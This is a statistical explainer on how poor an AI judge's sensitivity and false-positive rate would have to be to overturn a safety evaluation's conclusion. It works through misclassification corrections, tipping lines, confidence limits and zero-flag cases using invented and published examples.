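# Tipping-point analysis: how poor an AI judge must be to overturn a safety conclusion

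## Judge error rates and the question a tipping-point analysis asks

A tipping-point analysis checks a conclusion that rests on a quantity nobody has measured well. The analyst computes how far the quantity would have to move before the conclusion failed, and readers decide whether a value that extreme is believable. The idea comes from causal inference and from clinical trials with missing data. In AI safety, the doubtful quantity is the error rate of an AI model that grades other AI models.

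To measure how often a language model produces harmful text, a tester sends it a batch of prompts and counts the harmful responses. Only the response is judged, so a clean refusal of a dangerous request counts as harmless. Reading every response by hand is slow and expensive. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, for example, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 9,415 Chinese-language queries to four models and had 37,660 responses to label. Testers therefore usually use an AI judge, either a general-purpose language model with written instructions or a classifier trained for the purpose, to label each response harmful or harmless. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as the main way to evaluate safety at scale.

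"Truly harmful" means harmful by some reference standard, usually the verdict of human readers applying a written policy. The boundaries of that standard are not always clear. Yang and colleagues keep a third label, "disputed", for responses that don't get a stable verdict. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four safety judges, counted a response as harmful if it complied with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge's error rates are always relative to one such standard, so they can get worse just because the standard changed.

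### A thousand responses

Suppose a judge has read 1,000 responses and, for once, somebody knows the truth about every one of them. The figures are invented.

| | Judge flags it as harmful | Judge leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Six quantities follow from the table:

- The harm rate, π, is the true share of responses that are harmful: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
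- The flagged rate, p, is the share that the judge labels harmful: 78 of 1,000, or 7.8%.
- Sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity, Sp, is the share of truly harmless responses that the judge leaves unflagged: 912 of 950, or 96%.
- The false-positive rate, f, is one minus specificity: 38 of 950, or 4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful: 40 of 78, or 51%.

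In a real evaluation the tester sees only the bottom row.

This judge agrees with the truth on 952 responses out of 1,000, only two more than a judge that never flagged anything. When harm is rare, readers can therefore learn very little from an agreement rate. Alloula and colleagues complain that judges are rarely evaluated on anything beyond their agreement with humans on simple, static benchmarks.

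The denominators are easy to mix up. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 harmful responses and 43 of the 314 harmless ones. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 3/500, but only harmful responses can be false negatives, so the rate should be 3/186, or 1.6%. From these counts, sensitivity is 98.4%, specificity 86.3% and precision 81%.

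The slip does little damage there, but reusing the precision elsewhere would do more, because precision depends on how common harm is and humans had labelled 37% of that sample harmful. Yang and colleagues found unsafe-response rates of only 0.93% to 3.35% on their plain queries, before any adversarial rewording. If the *SARSteer* judge kept its sensitivity and specificity but were applied to responses with a harm rate of 1%, it would flag about 14.5% of them, and only about 7% of those flags would be correct. Unlike precision, sensitivity and specificity can in principle carry over from one set of responses to another.

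### From the flagged rate back to the harm rate

Flags come from two groups. Truly harmful responses make up a share π of the total, and the judge flags a share Se of them. Truly harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − π, and the judge flags a share 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives the misclassification equation:

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

With the table's figures, 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.078. Collecting the terms in π turns the equation into p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·π, and solving for π gives

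π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the table, this gives 0.038 / 0.76 = 0.05, the true harm rate. The numerator subtracts the flags that a completely harmless model would still receive. Dividing by the denominator adjusts for how well the judge tells the two groups apart.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. The method requires a calibration set of responses labeled by both a human and the judge. The tester estimates the two rates from that set, puts them into the formula, and builds a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the calibration set and the main set. In the paper's simulations, these intervals contained the true value about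 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel.

Numbers taken from Lee and colleagues need relabelling because their positive class is "correct", whereas here it is "harmful". Their sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good responses that the judge passes, which is specificity in the terms used here, and their specificity, q₀, is sensitivity. The judge in their running example, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, therefore catches 70% of harmful responses and clears 90% of harmless ones. The formula has the same form under both conventions, so mixing up the rates doesn't produce a visible error in the algebra. In the table's example, mixing them up gives a harm rate of minus 16%.

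The formula can also give a negative result without any such mistake. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false-positive rate. Analysts commonly report zero in that case. The negative result may be due to chance, but it may also mean that the assumed specificity is wrong for these responses.

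The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J. It equals Se − f, the gap between how often the judge flags harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags at random, whose flagged rate is the same whatever the harm rate. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and just above zero it gives an answer but magnifies errors in its inputs. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected harm rate by 1.3 points at J = 0.76 and by 10 points at J = 0.10. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J².

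Some judges are this weak. Fiedler measured how well Mistral Large graded biology answers from another model, Gemma 3 12B, and got a J of 0.09 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25), which is consistent with guessing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one widely used safety classifier was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful prompts and 58% of another's, in samples split evenly between harmful and harmless responses. On an even split, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so those figures give a J of roughly −0.10 and 0.16. They probably understate the classifier's accuracy, because humans had labelled only responses that a different judge had already flagged, which removes the easy refusals that almost any judge gets right.

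### Why the two rates are so uncertain

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which often rest on few human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews as similar or not, with a calibration set of 164 pairs. The specificity of 96.8% comes from three mistakes in 94 pairs. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate therefore runs from about 1% to about 9%, which is wide if the quantity being measured is itself a few per cent.

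The thousand responses show the same problem. Suppose the tester had estimated sensitivity from 100 harmful responses and specificity from 100 harmless ones. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, the corrected harm rate of 5% would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so any rate from zero to 10% would be consistent with the data. About four-fifths of that variance comes from the specificity estimate, because nearly all the responses are harmless and a small error in f applies to every harmless response.

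More labels would narrow the margin, but only if they came from the right responses. Testers often take a judge's error rates from an earlier validation set. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even when the harm rate differs between the two sets, provided the judge has the same error rate on harmful responses in both sets, and likewise on harmless ones. They acknowledge that differences in length, style or prompt type could break this assumption.

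There is a good deal of evidence that a judge's error rates change with the material it judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of the output could raise a judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. A judge validated at 80% sensitivity might then have a sensitivity of 56%. All seven judges that Yang and colleagues tested caught less harm when the prompt used an acrostic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges did better on explicit content such as violence than on unsafe financial advice. A published pair of error rates is therefore an average over some mixture of styles, prompts and topics, and the next evaluation will have a different mixture.

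The tester can deal with this in three other ways. The first is to measure the judge's errors afresh on human-labelled responses from the current evaluation, either by estimating Se and Sp or by using prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average error directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two in large samples. The second is to put a prior on the rates, a probability distribution over their plausible values, and carry that uncertainty through to the harm rate. The third is to confine both rates to intervals, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does. This gives a steadier estimate, but with some bias if the intervals miss the true rates. Each method needs fresh labels or a defensible belief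 about the judge to produce an estimate.

### Solving for the error rates

A tipping-point analysis begins at the other end, with the conclusion. The equation it needs is already in use for a different purpose. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, want to certify that a model's failure rate lies below a limit, here written τ. They convert the limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flagged rate, f + (Se − f)·τ, estimate Se and f from human labels, and check whether the observed flagged rate falls below the converted limit by a sufficient margin. To find a tipping point, one treats the flagged rate as given and the error rates as unknown:

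p = f + (Se − f)·τ

Any pair of Se and f that satisfies this equation puts the corrected harm rate exactly at the limit.

Suppose the tester with 78 flags in 1,000 reports that the model's harm rate is below 10%. If the false-positive rate is 4%, the equation gives a harm rate of exactly 10% when Se = 42%, so the conclusion holds only if the judge catches more than 42% of harmful responses. The tester doesn't need to know the judge's exact sensitivity, only whether it could be that low.

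The tipping point depends on f. If the judge raises no false alarms, every flag is real harm and the tipping point rises to 78%, which leaves much less room for the judge to miss harm. Because one equation links two unknowns, sensitivity and f, the tipping points form a line, which analysts usually draw as a contour plot. Sampling error in the flagged rate also matters. A 95% interval around 7.8% extends to about 9.5%, and at that rate, with f at 4%, the tipping sensitivity is 59%.

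Which judge errors matter most depends on the conclusion being tested. If the conclusion is that the harm rate is below a limit, the main threat is low sensitivity, because the judge may miss too much harm. False positives raise the raw flagged rate, which makes the conclusion look harder to support than it is. *SARSteer* calls its judge-based attack success rates upper bounds for this reason, since its judge made 43 false alarms and only three misses. Once an analyst corrects for false positives, they no longer make the estimate conservative, and assuming more false alarms than the judge actually raised makes the corrected harm rate too low.

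"Harm is present" is the claim that at least some of the flagged responses are truly harmful. It fails if false positives could account for every flag, which happens once the false-positive rate f reaches the flagged rate p, or 7.8% in the example, whatever the sensitivity. The claim is fragile when harms are rare, because the relative error includes the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows. At a harm rate of 1%, a false-positive rate of 2% adds almost two percentage points to the flagged rate, whereas lowering sensitivity from 100% to 50% removes half a point. False flags can be the majority in practice. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, humans read 6,642 judge-flagged responses and rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the harmful and harmless shares.

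The conclusion that model A is safer than model B can survive judge error if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. The false-positive terms then cancel, and the gap in flagged rates is p_A − p_B = J·(π_A − π_B), where π is the true rate of unsafe outputs and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A mediocre judge shrinks this gap, so chance may obscure it, but the expected order is correct as long as J is positive. Differential error, meaning error rates that differ between the two models, can reverse the ranking even when the judge's average accuracy looks respectable.

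## A model that passes a harm-rate limit

In a hypothetical example, a tester collects 10,000 responses from a model, and an AI judge flags 60 of them as harmful, so the flagged rate p is 0.6%. The harm-rate limit τ is 1%, and the tester reports that the model passes. Nobody has measured the judge's error rates on these responses.

A model exactly at the limit would have produced 100 harmful responses. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms, so all 60 flags are real. The model is then at the limit if the judge missed another 40, which would make the judge's sensitivity 60%. The tester is right if the judge catches more than 60% of harmful responses, but the model is over the limit if the judge catches less than that. At the tipping point, 40 of the 9,940 responses the judge didn't flag are harmful, or about one in 250.

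### The tipping line

To allow for false alarms, put the limit τ in place of the harm rate in the misclassification equation and solve for sensitivity:

Se* = [p − (1 − Sp)(1 − τ)] / τ

where the asterisk marks the tipping value. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2026), a paper on missing data, describes the same procedure in general terms: fix every unknown but one, set the expression to the value at which the conclusion changes, and solve for the one that is left.

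At Sp = 1 the second term disappears and Se* = p/τ = 0.60, as before. At Sp = 0.998 the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of the 9,900 harmless responses, or about 20, so only about 40 of the 60 flags are correct. Since there are 100 harmful responses, the tipping sensitivity drops to about 0.40. The slope of the line is −(1 − τ)/τ, here −99, so each extra 0.1 percentage point of false positives lowers the tipping sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

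With perfect specificity, the tipping sensitivity is the flagged rate divided by the limit. Ten flags would put it at 0.10, and 90 flags at 0.90. With more than 100 flags, the tester can't claim a pass without arguing that some flags are false.

Some judges fall well below the tipping sensitivity of 0.60. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which checked conversations with customer-transaction agents, caught about 20% of the known failure patterns. If the judge in the constructed case were that weak and raised no false alarms, the harm rate would be 3%, three times the limit.

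### Why perfect specificity is the worst case

Because the number of flags is already known, a judge with more false alarms makes the tester's conclusion safer. Each false alarm among the 60 flags means the judge found one fewer harmful response, and the estimate of how many it missed shrinks in proportion. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 50%. If all 60 flags are real, they imply about 120 harmful responses, and the model fails. If 20 of the flags are false, the 40 real ones imply about 80, and the model passes.

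The corrected harm rate is (p − f)/(Se − f), where f is the false-positive rate. Its derivative with respect to f is −(Se − p)/(Se − f)², which is negative whenever Se is larger than p, that is, whenever the judge flags harmful responses more often than it flags responses in general. The corrected harm rate therefore falls as f rises and is highest at f = 0.

A tester who wants to defend a "safe" verdict can therefore set f to zero. This reduces the tipping line to the single number p/τ, and no critic can object that the tester assumed too many false alarms. Borrowing a false-positive rate from an older validation set is riskier. Suppose the judge's true rates are Se = 0.40 and f = 0.1%. The 60 flags then imply a harm rate of 1.25%, which is over the limit. A tester who knows the sensitivity but assumes f = 0.4% will report a corrected harm rate of 0.5% and pass the model.

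### Reading the contour plot

The tipping line applies to a single harm-rate limit. A contour plot shows the corrected harm rate for every combination of the judge's error rates, so readers can apply a different limit.

The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate f and the vertical axis is the sensitivity Se. Each point in the plot is one possible judge. For each point the analyst computes (p − f)/(Se − f), the harm rate that the 60 flags would imply if the judge had those error rates, and then joins up the points that give the same answer. The joined points form straight lines, because for a fixed harm rate the misclassification equation is linear in Se and f. In the constructed case, three of these lines run through the following sensitivities:

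| False-positive rate f | Line for a harm rate of 0.5% | Line for 1% (the tipping line) | Line for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none (would need Se = 1.20) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.4% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

On the plot, the 1% line falls from a sensitivity of 0.60 at the left edge to almost zero at f = 0.6%. The model's corrected harm rate is under the limit for judges above this line and over the limit for judges below it. For example, a judge with Se = 0.80 and f = 0.1% lies between the 0.5% and 1% lines and gives a corrected harm rate of 0.63%.

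The 0.5% line never reaches the left edge of the plot, where there are no false alarms. A harm rate of 0.5% allows only 50 harmful responses, and without false alarms all 60 flagged responses would be harmful. The line meets the top edge at f = 0.1%. To claim a harm rate below 0.5%, a tester would therefore need to show that the judge raises false alarms, however good its sensitivity is.

All the lines meet where Se = f = p, at 0.6% on both axes. A judge at that point has J = 0, so its flags carry no information about the harm rate. Near that point, the lines are close together. At f = 0.5%, for example, a drop in sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.06 raises the corrected harm rate from 0.5% to about 2%. Fiedler describes the same instability in terms of the variance of the correction. An analyst whose best guess is near this point shouldn't put much trust in any single corrected figure.

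When f is above 0.6%, the corrected harm rate is negative for any judge that does better than chance. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 100 false alarms, but the judge raised only 60 flags. The flagged rate is therefore an upper limit on f, allowing for sampling error. The judge with a 4% false-positive rate in the earlier thousand-response example could not plausibly have produced so few flags.

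*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* follows the common practice of reporting a negative corrected rate as zero. Here, that practice would turn 60 flags into a reported harm rate of zero, and the verdict would look most certain where the assumed error rate contradicts the data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, ran into the same problem on a film dataset. Its specificity estimate for that dataset was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper calls the correction unusable in such a case.

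A medical study, *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head CT* (2026), has a better solution. Its reference standard was the consensus of radiologists, which may contain errors, so the study drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates for the radiologists and recomputed the software's accuracy for each pair. It discarded pairs that produced negative counts and planned to report the share that remained. A low share would mean that the assumed error rates fit the data badly, which setting the result to zero would hide.

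The same study also recomputed its results on a grid of nine fixed combinations. A grid is easy to report but, unlike a tipping line, it covers only the values chosen for it. The lowest sensitivity on this grid was 95%, although the study's random draws centred on 92%.

### The plot in epidemiology

Epidemiologists drew plots of this kind long before AI judges existed. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2006) studied cigarette smoking and invasive pneumococcal disease, a serious bacterial infection. They used a case-control study, which compares how common an earlier exposure was among people with and without a disease. Researchers usually summarize the result as an odds ratio, which here is the odds of having smoked among the patients divided by the odds among the others. If the records of who smoked contain mistakes, the odds ratio is wrong.

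The correction works much as it does for a harm rate. Let p₁ be the recorded share of smokers among the patients and p₀ the recorded share among the others. If the records have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both groups, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each group gives

corrected odds ratio = (p₁ − f)(Se − p₀) / [(p₀ − f)(Se − p₁)]

Chu and colleagues used a contour plot to show how the corrected odds ratio depends on sensitivity and specificity.

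Other charts of misclassification work in the opposite direction, from the true value to the observed one. Martin's *Graphical Examples of Misclassification Bias* reproduces one that starts from a true odds ratio of 2.67, with 20% of the comparison group exposed, and shows the odds ratio a study would observe at given error rates. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, for example, the observed odds ratio would be about 1.9. Such charts are good for teaching how much errors can distort a result, but a tipping-point analysis has to start from the observed number, as Chu and colleagues did, because the true one is unknown.

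Correcting for a judge's errors can move the harm rate across the limit, and the 1% contour runs through the region where real judges might be. In the odds-ratio plot, by contrast, correction can't change which group has the larger share of smokers, provided both groups share the same error rates and the records are better than chance. An observed odds ratio above 1 therefore stays above 1 everywhere in the possible part of that plot, and the contours show only how strong the association is.

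A plot of fixed values doesn't give an interval for the odds ratio, so Chu and colleagues also put prior distributions on sensitivity and specificity, allowed the two to be correlated, and computed the resulting distribution of the odds ratio. Mak et al., in *Robust Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Exposure Misclassification*, warn that this kind of result is especially sensitive to the choice of prior when there is a lot of misclassification. That is a good reason to print the tipping line next to any Bayesian estimate, since the line doesn't depend on a prior and readers who disagree with the analyst's prior can still use it.

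### Two tipping points, one for the estimate and one for the confidence limit

The analysis so far has treated the flagged rate as exactly 0.6%, but in another 10,000 responses from the same model, the judge might flag 50, or 70. The one-sided 95% upper limit on 60 flags is about 74.4 flags, or 0.744%. If the long-run flagged rate were higher than that, the judge would flag 60 or fewer of 10,000 responses less than 5% of the time. The limit is one-sided because only a count that is low by chance threatens a "safe" verdict.

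Replacing 0.6% with 0.744% in the formula raises the whole tipping line. At f = 0, the tipping sensitivity rises from 0.60 to about 0.74, and at f = 0.2%, it rises from 0.40 to about 0.55.

If the judge's sensitivity is above 0.60, the tester's best estimate of the harm rate is below 1%. Above 0.74, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%, provided the judge really has that sensitivity. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.65 and no false alarms supports only the weaker claim, because the corrected harm rate is 0.92% but the upper confidence limit is 1.14%. A report that gives one tipping point without saying which claim it refers to could badly mislead people.

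More responses bring the two closer together. With the same flagged rate and no false alarms:

| Responses | Flags | Upper limit on the flagged rate | Tipping sensitivity for the estimate | Tipping sensitivity for the confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1.18% | 0.60 | none below 1 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 0.74% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 0.64% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

With 1,000 responses, the upper limit would be above 1% even if the judge caught every harmful response. With 100,000, the sampling error is nearly gone, but the tipping sensitivity can't fall below 0.60 no matter how many responses the tester adds. Beyond that point, it is only worth spending money to reduce uncertainty about the judge.

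The upper limit of 0.744% also assumes that the responses are independent. If the 10,000 responses were 20 answers to each of 500 prompts, a few bad prompts could account for most of the flags, and the true limit would be higher. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had similarly grouped data, with many pairs of review comments from the same paper. The study computed its intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs and redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. A tester could resample whole prompts in the same way.

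Medical statisticians report both kinds of tipping point. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (2026) works through a simulated comparison of treatments in which some patients never return their questionnaires. It assumes that the missing patients in the treatment group did worse than predicted, and increases the assumed gap until the result changes. The result loses statistical significance at a gap of about 4.7 points on the questionnaire's scale, where the confidence interval begins to include zero, and the estimated benefit disappears at 7.2 points. The measured differences between patients who responded and patients who didn't were equivalent to about 4 to 6 points. The first tipping point falls within that range and the second somewhat above it, so reporting only the 7.2 would have made the result look more robust than it is.

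A conclusion can also tip without crossing any limit. *Tipping point analysis for the between-arm correlation in an arm-based evidence synthesis* (2024) counts a result as changed once the estimate has moved by 15% or 30% from its original value. With no false alarms again, the harm rate in the constructed case is 15% above the flagged rate when sensitivity falls to 0.87, and 30% above it at 0.77. This definition is useful if somebody intends to quote the 0.6%, perhaps to estimate how many users will see harmful text, but a pass-or-fail decision depends on the distance to the limit.

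### Testing the limit with measured error rates

Feng and colleagues measure the judge's error rates instead of treating them as unknown. People and the judge both label a small set of responses, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. In the main simulation, the small set has 100 responses, the large set has 10,000, and the harm-rate limit is 25%. If a model's true harm rate is at or above the limit, they aim to keep the risk of certifying it to 5%.

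Write p_τ for the converted limit from the previous section, f + (Se − f)·τ, with Se and f estimated from the small set. The model passes if its flagged rate is below p_τ by a margin of 1.645·√V, where

V = p_τ(1 − p_τ)/n_J + τ²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − τ)²·f(1 − f)/n₀

Here n_J is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled set. The first term is the sampling error in the flagged rate, and the other two come from measuring the judge on a limited number of labels. At a limit of 1%, τ² is 0.0001 and (1 − τ)² is 0.98, so the false-positive term dominates.

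This can have strange effects when harm is rare. Suppose that in the constructed case people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, and the judge flags 80 of the harmful ones. If it flags none of the harmless ones, the estimate of f is zero, the converted limit is 0.80% and the margin is 0.16 points. The model passes with any flagged rate below 0.64%, so 60 flags are few enough. If the judge flags one harmless response, the estimate of f becomes 1%. The converted limit rises to 1.79%, but the margin grows to 1.64 points, so the model now needs a flagged rate below 0.15%. It fails because of one false alarm, even though false alarms should make a "safe" verdict easier to defend.

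Because f = 0 is the worst case, the tester can set f to zero and the test will stay cautious whatever the real false-positive rate is. All the labelling effort can then go into harmful responses. With 100 of those, the judge would have to flag at least 76 for the model to pass with 60 flags. That rate of 0.76 is only slightly above the 0.74 needed if the judge's sensitivity were known exactly.

The theorem's guarantee is a little weaker than the finite-sample control of false-certification risk described in the paper's abstract. It bounds the risk at the chosen level plus a term of unspecified size that shrinks with the square roots of n_J, n₁ and n₀. The risk stayed at about 5% in the paper's experiments, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is extremely small, and failures are rare near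 a 1% limit. The design also draws the human-labelled set at random, so if the true harm rate is 0.6%, a set of 100 responses will contain no harmful ones more than half the time, and sensitivity can't then be estimated. At a harm rate near the simulation's 25% limit, a set of that size would contain about 25 harmful responses.

One of the paper's examples shows how a small human-labelled set can mislead the test. A classifier of offensive text had a true error rate of 41% against a limit of 30%, so it should have failed. The human-labelled set gave the judge an estimated sensitivity of 100% and an estimated false-positive rate of 52.9%, which fit a set of 25 labels (the judge flagged 8 of 8 errors and 9 of 17 correct answers). These estimates raised the converted limit to 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of answers, so the test wrongly certified the classifier. A contour plot would have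 revealed the problem, because the flagged rate was below the estimated false-positive rate and the corrected error rate was about minus 17%. The test doesn't check for this, but a check would be easy to add.

A tester could also ignore the judge and simply count the harmful responses in the human-labelled set. Feng and colleagues work out when this is the better choice. In large samples, the test that uses the judge is more likely to certify a model that really is below the limit if and only if

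(Se − f)² > [τ²·Se(1 − Se)/π + (1 − τ)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − π)] / [π(1 − π)]

where π is the model's true harm rate. The condition exists because the human labels have to do a different job in each test. Used alone, they measure the harm rate directly. In the combined test they measure the judge, and if the judge is poor, the error in measuring it is larger than the error in a direct count.

With a limit of 1% and a true harm rate of 0.6%, a judge with no false positives needs a sensitivity above 0.74 to be worth using. This matches the tipping sensitivity for the confidence limit only by coincidence. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 needs a false-positive rate below about 0.34%. If the limit and the harm rate were 25 times higher, at 25% and 15%, the same judge could have a false-positive rate of almost 8%. So when harm is rare, false positives make it much harder to prove by measurement that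 a model is safe, although they don't cast doubt on a "safe" verdict.

Testing with human labels alone requires many labels at such a low limit. The direct test in the paper can't certify any model at 1% with fewer than 268 labels, even if every response is harmless. The tester would need about 3,300 labels to have an 80% chance of certifying a model whose true harm rate is 0.6%. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the test in the experiments, but Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it shows the judge's two error rates.

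They also try restricting those rates to ranges the tester already believes, such as a sensitivity of at least 0.5. This makes the test more powerful, especially when there are few human labels, but if the judge is worse than the assumed minimum, the test may certify unsafe models more often than it should. A strong enough assumption can determine by itself whether the model passes. In the constructed case, with f set to zero and an assumed minimum sensitivity of 0.80, the model would pass even if the judge had caught only half of the 100 harmful responses that people labelled.

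## A production judge that flagged nothing

A judge in daily use may flag nothing for weeks. The usual correction doesn't help then, because the corrected harm rate is zero however many failures the judge misses. A long run of unflagged responses is still good evidence of a low harm rate if readers can be confident that the judge catches at least some harm. *Catching One in Five*, the study of a customer-transaction agent, concludes that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people also read some of the conversations. That is right for the system in the study but too strong as a general rule.

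### The ordering agent and its gate

The agent takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order after the customer confirms. A program generated the test conversations ("rounds") from 34 types of scenario. Most rounds had five to nine customer messages. The failures here are mostly quality defects, such as an item in the cart that nobody ordered. These failures take the place of harmful responses in the formulas.

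An AI judge read each conversation and gave pass-or-fail scores for intent, brand voice and personalization. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate check, the gate, decided whether the conversation passed. The gate didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

An analyst looked for failures independently by reading the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls. The analyst recorded a "pattern" only when the same problem recurred across several conversations, scenario types or languages. One batch contained nine patterns and, by the study's count, the gate caught two. That is a recall, or sensitivity, of 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. Pooled recall across batches is about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none and the analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects.

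### What zero flags can rule out

With no flags, the best estimate of the false-positive rate is also zero, and the corrected harm rate is 0/Se, which is zero for any sensitivity above zero and undefined at zero. The estimate therefore has no useful tipping point, because only a judge that catches nothing could overturn it. The study concludes that anyone given a 0% rate "cannot bound the true rate at all without independent (human) data".

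Zero flags in 5,000 responses are stronger evidence of a low flag rate than zero flags in 100. If the long-run flag rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had performed a particular operation more than 30 times without a disaster.

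Using that upper limit in place of the flagged rate gives a tipping point for the confidence limit, as with the 60 flags earlier. At perfect specificity it is

Se* = (3/n) / τ

For a harm-rate limit of 1%, the results are:

| Responses, none flagged | Upper limit on the flagged rate | Tipping sensitivity | Upper limit on the harm rate if Se = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | none below 1 | 15% |
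| 300 | 1% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30 | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06 | 0.3% |

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 needs about 1,500 unflagged responses to support a harm rate below 1%, so 5,000 are more than enough. At a harm rate of 1%, they would include about 50 harmful responses, and a judge with a one-in-five chance of catching each would miss all 50 only about once in 70,000 tries.

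According to the study, nobody measured the gate's specificity. This affects the study's other calculation, in which a flagged rate of 10% and a recall of about 0.2 imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed specificity. The missing measurement doesn't weaken the zero-flag calculation, because perfect specificity is the worst case for a "safe" verdict.

The calculation needs a sensitivity above the tipping value, and the lack of flags can't establish that. The evidence will usually come from human labels, so the study's claim that the flags alone set no limit is literally correct. But the labels can come from an earlier set of responses if the judge's sensitivity carries over to the new ones. With 5,000 unflagged responses, the labels only have to show that the judge catches more than 6% of harmful responses.

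People often leave out the judge's sensitivity. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts give an upper limit of 0.57%. Kaur explains that the rate depends on the scoring rule, so the 0.57% is a limit on how often the judge flags responses. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.2, the limit on the harm rate would be about 2.9%.

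In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI scanners to search test transcripts for flaws, such as answers that a model could look up. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% would require 59 transcripts without a flag from a perfect scanner, or about 120 from a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.5. They assumed no false positives because people would check every flag.

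They described 0.5 as a conservative assumption, but five of the eight sensitivities measured across two scanner models and four types of flaw were lower. The eight ranged from 0.17 to 0.93. At a sensitivity of 0.17, the scanner would need about 350 transcripts. The 95% interval for that estimate starts at zero, where no number of transcripts would be enough.

Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. Mohl and colleagues estimate that at a flaw rate of 10%, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 flawed ones. They reduced the work by choosing extra transcripts that the scanners had flagged, but a tester whose judge has flagged nothing can't do this.

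### Could this gate have a sensitivity of 0.2?

The 22% recall (two of nine patterns) probably doesn't describe the gate. According to the study's batch labels, the nine patterns came from the first 31 of the 100 conversations in which the gate flagged nothing, so the gate can't have caught two of them by failing a conversation. The two catches may instead come from a separate log of low quality scores.

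The study gives an upper limit of 13% on the gate's recall for the 23 confirmed defects, which excludes 0.2. Since the gate ignores the quality scores, its sensitivity to most defects may be exactly zero. If the tipping sensitivity were 0.06, it would be easy to believe that many judges reach it, but anyone who had read this gate's code would have good reason to doubt that the gate does.

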